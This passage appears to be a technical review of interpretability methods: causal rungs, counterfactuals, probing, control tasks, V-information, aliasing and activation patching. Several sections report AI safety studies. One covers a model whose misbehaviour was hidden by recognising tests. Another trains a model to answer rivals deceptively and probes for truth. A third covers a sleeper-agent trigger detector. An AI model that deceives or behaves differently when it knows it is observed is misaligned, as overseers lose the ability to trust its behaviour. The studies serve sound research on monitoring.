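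The figure describes the wording of claims rather than the quality of the findings, and it depends on how certain words are read. The coding rules put "encodes" and "represents" on the counterfactual rung, though many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode something. Hedged claims ("may encode") counted the same as unhedged ones. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the claims whose gap rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the share fell to 47%. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial annotation. When seven models classified the claims independently, their agreement on which rung the wording belonged to was only moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

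### The argument for naming all three

The case that Joshi and colleagues make can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. To say that a component computes, mediates or controls something is to make a claim about causes inside the network.
2. Evidence on one rung does not establish a claim on a higher rung.
3. Evidence on the right rung can still fit several explanations.
4. Explanations that agree on every test so far can disagree in new conditions.
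5. Researchers who want their findings to hold in new conditions should therefore state the estimand, the interventions and the explanations they cannot tell apart.

The premise about causes fits the use and mechanism questions well. It fits the presence question less well, because "a linear probe can decode number here" is not a causal claim.

Several findings support the premises about rival explanations. Researchers have found different circuits that account for the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues also cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on text unlike their training text.

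The premise about rungs rests on the Causal Hierarchy Theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues, according to which the rungs are, in general, distinct. But the theorem concerns people who have data without knowing the causal model that produced it, such as a doctor with trial results. Someone who has the full causal model can calculate answers on all three rungs, and a researcher with a network's weights seems to have that model.

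### Why a counterfactual might be hard to verify

A researcher can rerun a network with one number changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and withhold aspirin from a patient who took it yesterday. Joshi and colleagues still hold that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", and whether they are right depends on what the counterfactual is about.

Pearl's account uses structural causal models, which have exogenous variables, which come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, which the model computes using a set of equations. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that a simple feedforward network already has this form, with the input as the exogenous variables, the activations as the endogenous variables, and the weights supplying the equations. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) applies the same idea to language models with the slogan "the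 compute graph is the causal graph". Treating the network itself as a system of causes and effects does not imply that it has learned about causes in the world or that it reasons about them.

Joshi and colleagues use a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" to illustrate Pearl's three-step method for computing a counterfactual. They ask what the model would have output if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in".

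- *Abduction:* work out which outside factors explain the run that happened.
- *Action:* replace the layer 5 activations with those from the Colosseum prompt.
- *Prediction:* run the rest of the model with the outside factors unchanged.

In their view, ordinary activation patching carries out only the action step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two require.

For raw activations this is too pessimistic. The only outside factor in one pass through the network is the prompt, and the researcher already has it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* makes the same observation in general terms: with the input and the intervention fixed, nothing random remains inside the network. If *g* stands for the computation that follows *h*, including any paths from the prompt that bypass *h*, then

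*y[h ← h′](x₀) = g(h′, x₀)*

and the researcher can compute the right-hand side by running the model. This also matches the definition in *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), where a counterfactual is the result of an intervention with the same noise as in the original case. Here there is no noise to match. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the indirect effect of a component in just this way, as the difference between some measure of the output on a normal run and the same measure on the same prompt with the component changed. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open research question when patching coincides with a true counterfactual. For a single pass on a fixed prompt, with the output taken to be the model's probabilities, it does.

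### Counterfactuals about generated text

When a model writes text, software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) asked what a given text would have looked like if an altered model had written it. Answering this requires keeping the random draws the same.

Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 70% and "is" 30%, and the software picks "are". An intervention would have lowered the probability of "are" to 40%. The counterfactual question is whether the software would still have picked "are" with the intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the sampling with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the highest total. If the same random numbers are used with and without the intervention,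 any that produce "are" at 40% also produce it at 70%, so the chance that "are" would still have been picked is 40/70, or about 57%. If the software instead used separate random numbers for the normal and altered models, the chance would be 40%. Both methods produce "are" 70% of the time without the intervention and 40% with it, so comparing those rates cannot distinguish them.

This is a real case of two causal models that agree on every intervention but disagree on a counterfactual. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of sampling model partly on the grounds that psychologists have long used models of this form to describe choices. A researcher who saved the random numbers from the original run doesn't have to choose between the models, at least for that software. Holding the noise fixed also helped show that in GPT2-XL and Llama3-8b, interventions meant to have a narrow effect,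 such as changing gender, altered unrelated parts of the text.

### Counterfactuals about concepts

Counterfactuals are harder to answer when they are about a concept rather than a raw activation. For example, would the model have written "is" if it had treated "keys" as singular? The network's activations aren't labelled with concepts like subject number, so the researcher needs a mapping from activations to subject number, and then an activation *h′* that is singular under the mapping and otherwise unchanged.

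One could construct *h′* by copying the activation from "The key to the cabinet", subtracting a direction that a probe associates with plurals, or switching off a plural feature from a sparse autoencoder. Each method gives a definite value of *g(h′, x₀)*, and the values may differ. Running the model again cannot show which value answers the question about grammatical number, because that depends on what counts as changing only the number.

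The Eiffel Tower example shows how much the two kinds of counterfactual can differ. Later layers receive only layer 5's output. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the researcher replaces all of layer 5's output, at every position, with the output from "The Colosseum is in", the model must complete the Eiffel Tower prompt as it would the Colosseum one. This counterfactual about activations is certain, but it would be just as certain for any other layer, so it gives no evidence that layer 5 has anything in particular to do with location.

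A wrong mapping can also produce a wrong answer that looks well tested. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov's misleading feature in Pythia-70m promoted plural verbs but did not track the subject. A researcher who took it for a "plural subject" feature could compute what the model would do with it on, and would then misreport the result as what the model does with a plural subject.

As a safeguard, researchers can check the mapping against a small causal model written in advance, such as "the subject's number determines the verb's number". They swap the values in the proposed subspace between many pairs of prompts and see whether the verb changes as the model predicts. Joshi and colleagues classify this as evidence about a pattern across pairs of inputs, which falls short of a justified counterfactual for any single one. A different problem is that overwriting a value may create a state no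 input would produce. *The Tangled Web They Weave* guards against this with ablations that change the input and let the unmodified network compute everything else.

Even a correct counterfactual can mislead about which components contribute to an output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses overdetermination, where several similar causes are each enough to produce the same effect. If two heads each carry enough information to produce "are", removing either one alone doesn't change the output, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

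Counterfactual claims are therefore easy to establish for activations but hard for concepts. Joshi and colleagues' warning holds for concepts, which are what most readers of interpretability papers care about.

### The pragmatic objection

Some researchers argue that if a method works on a task with a measurable result, it doesn't need a proof that its features are the only possible ones. For example, adding a direction to a model's activations can make it refuse requests, probes can predict whether a statement is true, and chess grandmasters have learned new ideas from concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program.

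*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) is a prominent statement of this view. In it, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now tries the simplest methods first and judges progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal.

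Its main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and their understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete.

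The example also shows a weakness in the objection. The rate of misbehaviour rose to 8% after the subtraction, which is an interventional result and needs no theory of concepts. The claim that the model would have misbehaved at that rate if it had not recognised the test is a counterfactual about a concept, and the result doesn't establish it, because the subtraction might have changed something else that makes the model misbehave. Google DeepMind acknowledges this and describes the main difficulty as checking that the behaviour isn't just a side effect of the intervention.

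*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability by whether its findings lead to decisions and interventions outside the field. By its standards, a method should beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, its effects should carry over to other models and settings, and it should change the target behaviour without affecting unrelated ones. The paper does not require a formal proof of identifiability, but these tests would expose many of the failures that Joshi and colleagues worry about.

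### When success carries over

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if the task rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. For example, a monitor might read a direction in the activations to determine whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If its developers test it only on sentences like "The keys to the cabinets are", where both nouns have the same number, it will always be right, whether the direction tracks the subject or the noun nearest the verb. But if the direction tracks the nearest noun, the monitor will fail on "The keys to the cabinet are".

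Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transportability gives general conditions under which a causal effect found in one setting also holds in another, given how the settings differ. For the monitor, the relevant difference is whether the two nouns can disagree in number. If the developers knew the equivalence class, they would know which sentences to add before relying on the monitor.

Both sides cite the same failed prediction as support. Google DeepMind's team expected probes built on a few sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. The team took this as evidence of the value of proxy tasks, because months of improving reconstruction error had not revealed the problem. Joshi and colleagues concluded that the training data had not determined which features would generalise. These readings are compatible, because a test revealed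 the failure and identifiability offers an explanation for it.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks when researchers can test the new conditions directly. Google DeepMind warns against optimising too hard for a proxy, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions. It recommends asking what happens on different data. Joshi and colleagues accept that broad testing partly addresses reliability in use.

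Their reply is stronger when nobody can collect the relevant cases yet. Google DeepMind usually aims to prepare for future models, which it cannot study directly, so it needs some reason to expect today's results to apply to them. A proof of identifiability could provide part of that reason, but only if its assumptions also hold for the new models. Joshi and colleagues describe one method that provably recovers concepts when those concepts vary separately in the training examples. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them, and even when the method can separate them, the proof does not show that the network uses either one. Joshi and colleagues also have not shown that their framework can predict failures, which they leave to future work.

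## Is the information there?

Asking whether information is present in a network involves two questions. The first is whether the network's activations carry the information at all, and the second is whether a simple method, such as a linear probe, could extract it. For language models, the answer to the first is nearly always yes, so the second is usually more interesting.

### Information and usable format

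*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a standard transformer language model gives different prompts different activations at the last token. This holds for random starting weights and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, but it needed the activations at every position.

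In "The keys to the cabinet", the activation at the last word therefore determines the whole prompt, including whether "keys" is singular or plural, how many letters "cabinet" has, and anything else that can be worked out from the prompt. The activation at the first "The" depends only on the tokens up to that point, so it cannot carry the number of a later noun. Once the subject has appeared, though, its number is present in the activations of trained and untrained models alike, so finding it there doesn't show what a particular model has learned.

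Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four aspects of an internal state that people tend to run together when they call it a representation:

- *Information:* the state depends statistically on some feature of the world.
- *Usefulness:* the information matters for the system's task. A rat looking for food in a maze usually has no use for the texture of the walls.
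- *Usable format:* later parts of the system could extract the information. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of an object, but the brain must process them much further before a linear reader could find it.
- *Actual use:* the state has a causal effect on what happens downstream.

Baker and colleagues describe three levels at which researchers use the word "representation". At Level 1, any state that carries information counts. Level 2 adds that the information must be useful, in a usable format, or both. Level 3 requires that the system actually use the information. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because each suits different research, but claims at different levels need different evidence. The presence question covers information and format, while actual use falls under the use question.

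"Usable" means usable by a particular reader. As Baker and colleagues point out, an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone who has the key and the means to decrypt it.

### A property that no linear reader can extract

Suppose a small network has two units. Unit *a* is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 otherwise, and unit *b* does the same for the noun nearest the verb. We want to know whether that noun is an attractor, meaning that it differs from the subject in number. This is the exclusive-or of *a* and *b*, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

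| Prompt | *a* (subject plural) | *b* (nearest noun plural) | Attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The key to the cabinets | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four prompts are equally common, the property has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing both units' values removes all of it, but knowing only one removes none, since exactly half the prompts with a plural subject contain an attractor.

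A linear threshold answers "attractor" when *w₁a + w₂b + c* is greater than 0. To get all four prompts right, it would need:

*c ≤ 0,  w₂ + c > 0,  w₁ + c > 0,  w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0*

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0*, while adding the outer two gives *w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0*. These contradict each other, so a linear threshold can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, answering "attractor" whenever at least one noun is plural fails only on "The keys to the cabinets".

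If the next layer computes a third unit, *d*, which is 1 only when both nouns are plural, then the property equals *a + b − 2d*, and a linear reader gets every prompt right. The new unit changes only the format of the information, because *a* and *b* already determine *d*.

### How a researcher trains and tests a probe

To probe for the subject's number at "cabinet", a researcher would proceed roughly as follows:

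1. Write prompts in all four combinations of subject and attractor number. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) uses test sentences of this kind and labels the conditions SS, SP, PS and PP.
2. Run the model on each prompt without changing anything, and save the activation *h* at the last word in one layer. Label it 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular.
3. Set some of the prompts aside for testing, preferably ones whose nouns never occur in the training prompts.
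4. Fit the probe on the rest. A linear probe computes *p = g(w·h + b)*, where *g* squeezes the result into a probability, and training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For Pythia-1b, *w* has 2,048 entries.
5. Score the probe on the prompts set aside, and compare the result with guessing and with the same probe on an untrained network.

Training changes only the probe and leaves the language model's weights fixed, so a high score may reflect what the probe itself learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Since transformers do preserve the input, the most powerful probes would eventually succeed at every task, and their scores wouldn't distinguish between tasks.

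### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the same probe a second task that it can only memorise. For a part-of-speech task with 45 tags, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

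They tested this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. The table shows percentages for ELMo's first contextual layer. An MLP probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP did almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about how ELMo organises parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps a probe memorise their tags.

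The shuffled-label check still catches errors in current work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies directions that make a model carry out a task, such as naming an object's colour. In all six models, an MLP probe placed the right colour among its ten best guesses 82–88% of the time, but it did at least as well with shuffled labels (88–99%), so the high score is not evidence that the probe succeeded.

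Control tasks have their own weakness, which is that low selectivity can mean that word identity is easy to read from the activations, as well as that the probe is powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probing method reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that the method was learning little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. To memorise a word's tag, the probe has to recognise the word, and it gets that information from the activations. Testing on unseen nouns, as in the third step above, avoids the problem because a memorised label is useless for a noun that wasn't in the probe's training data.

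Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that some recommend simple probes and others the best-performing one, and it reports both linear and MLP results. A simple probe has less room to compute the property itself, but a more complex one may be needed if the network stores the property in a nonlinear form. Running both can show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of probe. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used linear probes to test whether a model had inferred its opponent's type. The probes' accuracy fell as the inference required more steps, and a probe with two hidden layers showed the same decline.

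### Measuring usable information

Mutual information, the standard measure from information theory, does not capture differences in how information is formatted. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of replacing every sentence with a unique integer. The integers have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do, even though they would be impractical to work with.

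Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that limits the reader. Let *V* be the set of readers allowed, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label *y* after reading *h* is the lowest average penalty that any reader in *V* can achieve:

*Hᵥ(y | h) = the minimum, over readers f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(y | h)*

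Here *f(y | h)* is the probability that the reader gives to the correct label. *Hᵥ(y)* is the same quantity for readers that ignore *h*. The usable information, which they call V-information, is the difference:

*Iᵥ(h → y) = Hᵥ(y) − Hᵥ(y | h)*

If half the subjects are plural, *Hᵥ(y)* is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the correct number a probability of 90%, the penalty is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the activations hold about 0.85 bits of linearly usable information. In the attractor example, the linear V-information is 0 bits. A linear probe can get at most three of the four prompts right, and it minimizes this penalty by giving each answer a probability of 50% on every prompt. Adding the unit *d* raises the linear V-information to 1 bit.

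Processing can increase V-information, but it can't increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare such processing to decrypting an intercepted message. The ciphertext already contains the enemy's plans, but an ordinary reader can't learn them until someone decrypts it. When *V* contains every possible function, V-information becomes ordinary mutual information.

Hewitt and colleagues show that a probe's score, measured with this penalty, estimates V-information. They also introduce conditional probing, which discounts information that a simpler baseline already provides. For example, the vector for the word "keys" marks it as plural before any layer has run, so a probe for plurality at "keys" will succeed whatever the layers do. Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the activation, then subtracts the first score from the second.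 When measured by ordinary comparison against a baseline, part-of-speech information in ELMo fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. When measured by conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, which suggests that most of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied.

V-information doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort by the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In one version, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes, the probe predicts each label and then trains on it before predicting the next. Each label adds −log₂ p bits to the message, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct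 label. A thousand balanced singular and plural labels take 1,000 bits to send directly. A probe that learns the pattern after a few examples might reduce that to 200, while one that has to memorise each noun would save much less. The result still depends on the type of probe the researcher chooses.

### Aliasing: when two properties coincide

Control tasks and V-information both assume that the researcher knows which property the labels describe. This assumption fails when two properties have the same value on every training example.

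In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Jayabahu studied this fault in probes meant to detect deception. Each prompt states a secret bit ("The access flag is currently set to 1"). The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, answering in a letter code that changes on every trial. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely in the evaluation.

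Jayabahu then fitted a linear probe on ally trials only and tested how well it recovered the true bit on rival trials. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen trial with bit 1 gets a higher score than one with bit 0, so guessing gives 0.5. In the final layer, the probe averaged 0.006 over three training runs, which means it ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

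It would be natural to read 0.006 as evidence that the model had hidden or erased the truth. But on ally trials the true bit and the answer the model should give are identical, so the labels for a "truth probe" and a "prescribed answer probe" are identical too, and training produces the same probe. On rival trials the two properties are opposites, so its two scores must add up to one:

*AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth*

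The probe that scored 0.006 for truth scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Held-out ally trials cannot reveal it, because truth and the prescribed answer coincide there as well. In another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials under the same system prompt, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986.

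The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may have read a stored copy of it. But the result shows that the truth was still linearly decodable while the other probe scored near zero. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the below-chance scores that other researchers have reported.

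The same thing can happen with subject-verb agreement. As with the monitor in the previous section, a probe fitted only on prompts whose two nouns match in number could be reading either noun. If it reads the second, its accuracy on the subject's number will be 0% for "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", and a careless researcher might conclude that a second noun with a different number erases the subject's number from the activations.

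Training on all four combinations separates the subject from the nearest noun, but not from the first noun. Separating the subject from the first noun requires prompts such as the earlier "Near the cabinets the key", which a researcher will add only after thinking of the first noun as an alternative.

When the property a probe is meant to detect only partly overlaps with another, a control task can measure how much the other property contributes to the probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so that only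 position helps predict them. The real probes beat the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### From "decodable" to "represents"

Papers often move from a probe's success to the statement that the model represents the property. Written out, the argument has a missing premise:

1. A linear probe can predict the subject's number from the activations at "cabinet".
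2. *Missing:* if a linear probe can predict a property from a model's activations, the model represents that property.
3. Therefore the model represents the subject's number.

Whether the missing premise is true depends on which of Baker and colleagues' levels we mean by "represents". At Level 1, the premise is nearly always true, but we learn very little from the conclusion, because in that sense the activations also represent the number of letters in "cabinet".

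At Level 2, the premise needs two assumptions. The first is that later layers could read the activations in the way the probe does. This is reasonable for linear probes, because attention heads and MLPs both begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs. The second is that the probe reads the subject's number and not something that coincides with it. Whether this holds depends on the training prompts, and testing on new examples from the same distribution isn't enough to establish it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) calls success on such a test "weak decodability", meaning only that the probe has found a linear signal correlated with the property.

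At Level 3 the premise is false. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states as a formal proposition that a property can be decodable even when setting it to different values leaves the output unchanged. The gap between decoding and use also appears in real systems. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention, such as removing the direction that the probe found and checking whether the verb changes.

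Some applications don't require evidence that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model that developers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The detector used a direction computed from pairs of prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and it identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. A monitor like this needs only a signal that correlates with the misbehaviour, but the correlation must persist in deployment, where aliasing could still make the monitor fail.

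### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe does not show that the information is absent. In a transformer, the activations after the subject always determine whether the subject is singular or plural, so Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe for this cannot fail because the information is missing. It may fail because the information is in the wrong format for that type of probe, the training set is too small, or the researcher chose a poor layer or position.

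Several experiments have found information that one decoding method missed. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tried a series of methods on 72 combinations of model and task. The simplest, the logit lens, compares an activation with the model's stored vector for each token, and it succeeded in 61. Only an MLP probe succeeded in five others, and every method failed in another five. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, although patching those activations changed the model's answer.

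In other cases, the information is too weak for any reader to do well. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, and a unit matches the subject's number on 60% of prompts, the unit carries some information, about 0.03 bits. But no reader of that unit alone can be right more than 60% of the time.

A failure shows only that probes of this type, with this much training data, could not extract the property from these activations. It is more informative when the same method succeeds elsewhere in the network. In a harder version of Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "The overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". The bit is the exclusive-or of which queue is longer and whether the rule specifies more or fewer. In Gemma-2-9B, linear probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached a perfect score in later layers. When the prompt stated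 the bit outright, probes could read it by layer 4. Because the same procedure worked in later layers, poor training probably does not explain the early failures. More likely, the earlier layers had not yet put the bit into a linear form, even though the prompt determined it.

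## Does the network use it, and where?

Probes don't show whether a network uses the information they detect. To find out, a researcher changes an internal value during a run and compares the output with that of a normal run.

### Use as a difference

For an internal value *z* and a prompt *x*, the indirect effect that Mueller and colleagues define can be written as

*IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))*

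Here *m* is a measure of the output, *z₁* is the value of *z* in a normal run, and *z₂* is the value the researcher puts in its place. For "The keys to the cabinet", a common choice for *m* is the logit difference, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A difference of 3 makes "are" about 20 times as probable as "is". If replacing a head's output lowers the difference from 3 to 1, the effect is 2.

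The question "Does the model use this head?" has no definite answer until the researcher chooses the replacement *z₂*, because different replacements can have different effects. The main methods differ mostly in which replacement they use.

### Ways to change an activation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation with its output on some other text.

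Activation patching also uses the output from another prompt, but the researcher picks that prompt to differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Choose two similar prompts, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet".
2. Run the model on one of them and save its activations.
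3. Run the model on the other, overwriting one activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Ablating an attention head disturbs all the information it carries, including information that the text is in English. Patching the head's output from one prompt into another changes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

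Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to an activation at some strength *c*, giving *h′ = h + cv*.

Amnesic probing, which *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced, removes a property that a probe can decode. The researcher trains a linear probe with weights *θ* and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along *θ*:

*h′ = h − (θ·h / ‖θ‖²) θ*

A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher keeps training probes and removing the directions they find until linear probes fail, then runs the rest of the model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four things to check. The property must be decodable at first, removing it must hurt performance, removing the same amount of random information must hurt performance less, and putting the property back must restore performance.

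| Method | Replacement | Form of the use question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does the output change if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The average over many prompts | Does the output depend on how the component varies between prompts? |
| Resample ablation | The output on other text | Does the output depend on the component responding to this text? |
| Activation patching | The output on a matched prompt | Does the component carry the difference between the two prompts to the output? |
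| Steering | The normal value plus a direction | Can this direction push the output? |
| Amnesic probing | The normal value minus the decodable directions | Does the output depend on this property in linear form? |

### Removing and reversing number in BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied amnesic probing to BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They found that BERT's choice of verb form relied on a linear encoding of number, with separate directions for nouns and verbs. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes the result as strong evidence that BERT uses this encoding, because the loss of number information corresponded precisely to the loss of accuracy.

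In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) reversed the number instead of only removing it. They found up to eight directions that separate singular from plural subjects and changed the activation's coordinate *λ* along each:

*λ′ = λ − αλ*

Setting *α* to 1 makes the coordinate zero, which should erase the number. Setting *α* to 2 makes the coordinate −*λ*, which should encode the opposite number.

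Reversal is the more demanding test. Losing the grammatical number should lower a model's accuracy to about 50%, but so could many other kinds of damage. Accuracy far below 50% suggests that the model is using the wrong number. When Hao and Linzen altered every position in layer 8, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. Altering words that are neither nouns nor verbs didn't make BERT worse at predicting them, but altering the same words along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 53.

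### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if replacing its output breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if restoring its output brings the behaviour back in a run that would otherwise fail. Patching, which copies activations from one run into another, can test both. Copying an activation from "The key to the cabinet" into a run on "The keys to the cabinet" (noising) tests whether that activation is necessary for predicting "are". Copying in the other direction (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient.

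These tests can disagree completely. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and the rest of the model turns their outputs *a* and *b* into a logit difference:

*D = −3 + 6 × min(1, a + b)*

The model prefers "are" whenever at least one head outputs 1.

| Run | *a* | *b* | *D* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys", normal | 1 | 1 | 3 | are |
| "The keys", A set to zero | 0 | 1 | 3 | are |
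| "The keys", B set to zero | 1 | 0 | 3 | are |
| "The keys", both set to zero | 0 | 0 | −3 | is |
| "The key", normal | 0 | 0 | −3 | is |
| "The key", A copied from "The keys" | 1 | 0 | 3 | are |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both breaks agreement because the model then chooses "is" for every subject. Each head is sufficient for "are" but not necessary, which is the overdetermination described earlier. If the model needed both heads to output 1, removing either would break agreement, and restoring just one after removing both would not repair it.

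The choice of ablation matters here too. If half the subjects are plural, each head's average output is 0.5. Mean-ablating both heads makes *a + b* equal to 1, so the model outputs "are" for every subject. Agreement is as broken as before, but a researcher who tests only plural subjects will see no effect.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, patching one component can flip a decision that no single ablation would flip. The cause is redundancy, as in the example.

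Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the model completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads called name movers help write the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the logit difference between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating eight backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

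Testing every combination of heads is impractical, since even GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Gong and colleagues instead remove a known set of heads and look for others whose ablation then has a larger effect. Their ranking identified the eight documented backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. But the researcher must already know which heads to remove first, which isn't possible in the two-head example because testing heads one at a time reveals neither.

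### Mediation and interaction

A component mediates an effect if the effect passes through it. Suppose changing head A changes the verb the model predicts. A might affect the verb through a later component B, or it might affect the verb directly while B also reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Ordinary patching of A cannot distinguish these cases. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which only one chosen component receives A's changed output and everything else receives the normal output.

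In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information around every component. Patching one component therefore leaves the rest of the model working from the original prompt, and the measured effect depends partly on what the rest is doing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that

*noising effect = denoising effect + interaction*

For head A in the example, the noising effect is 0, the denoising effect is 6 and the interaction is −6. One name mover in GPT-2 Small comes close to this pattern, with a noising effect of 0.294, a denoising effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281. It ranks first among the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

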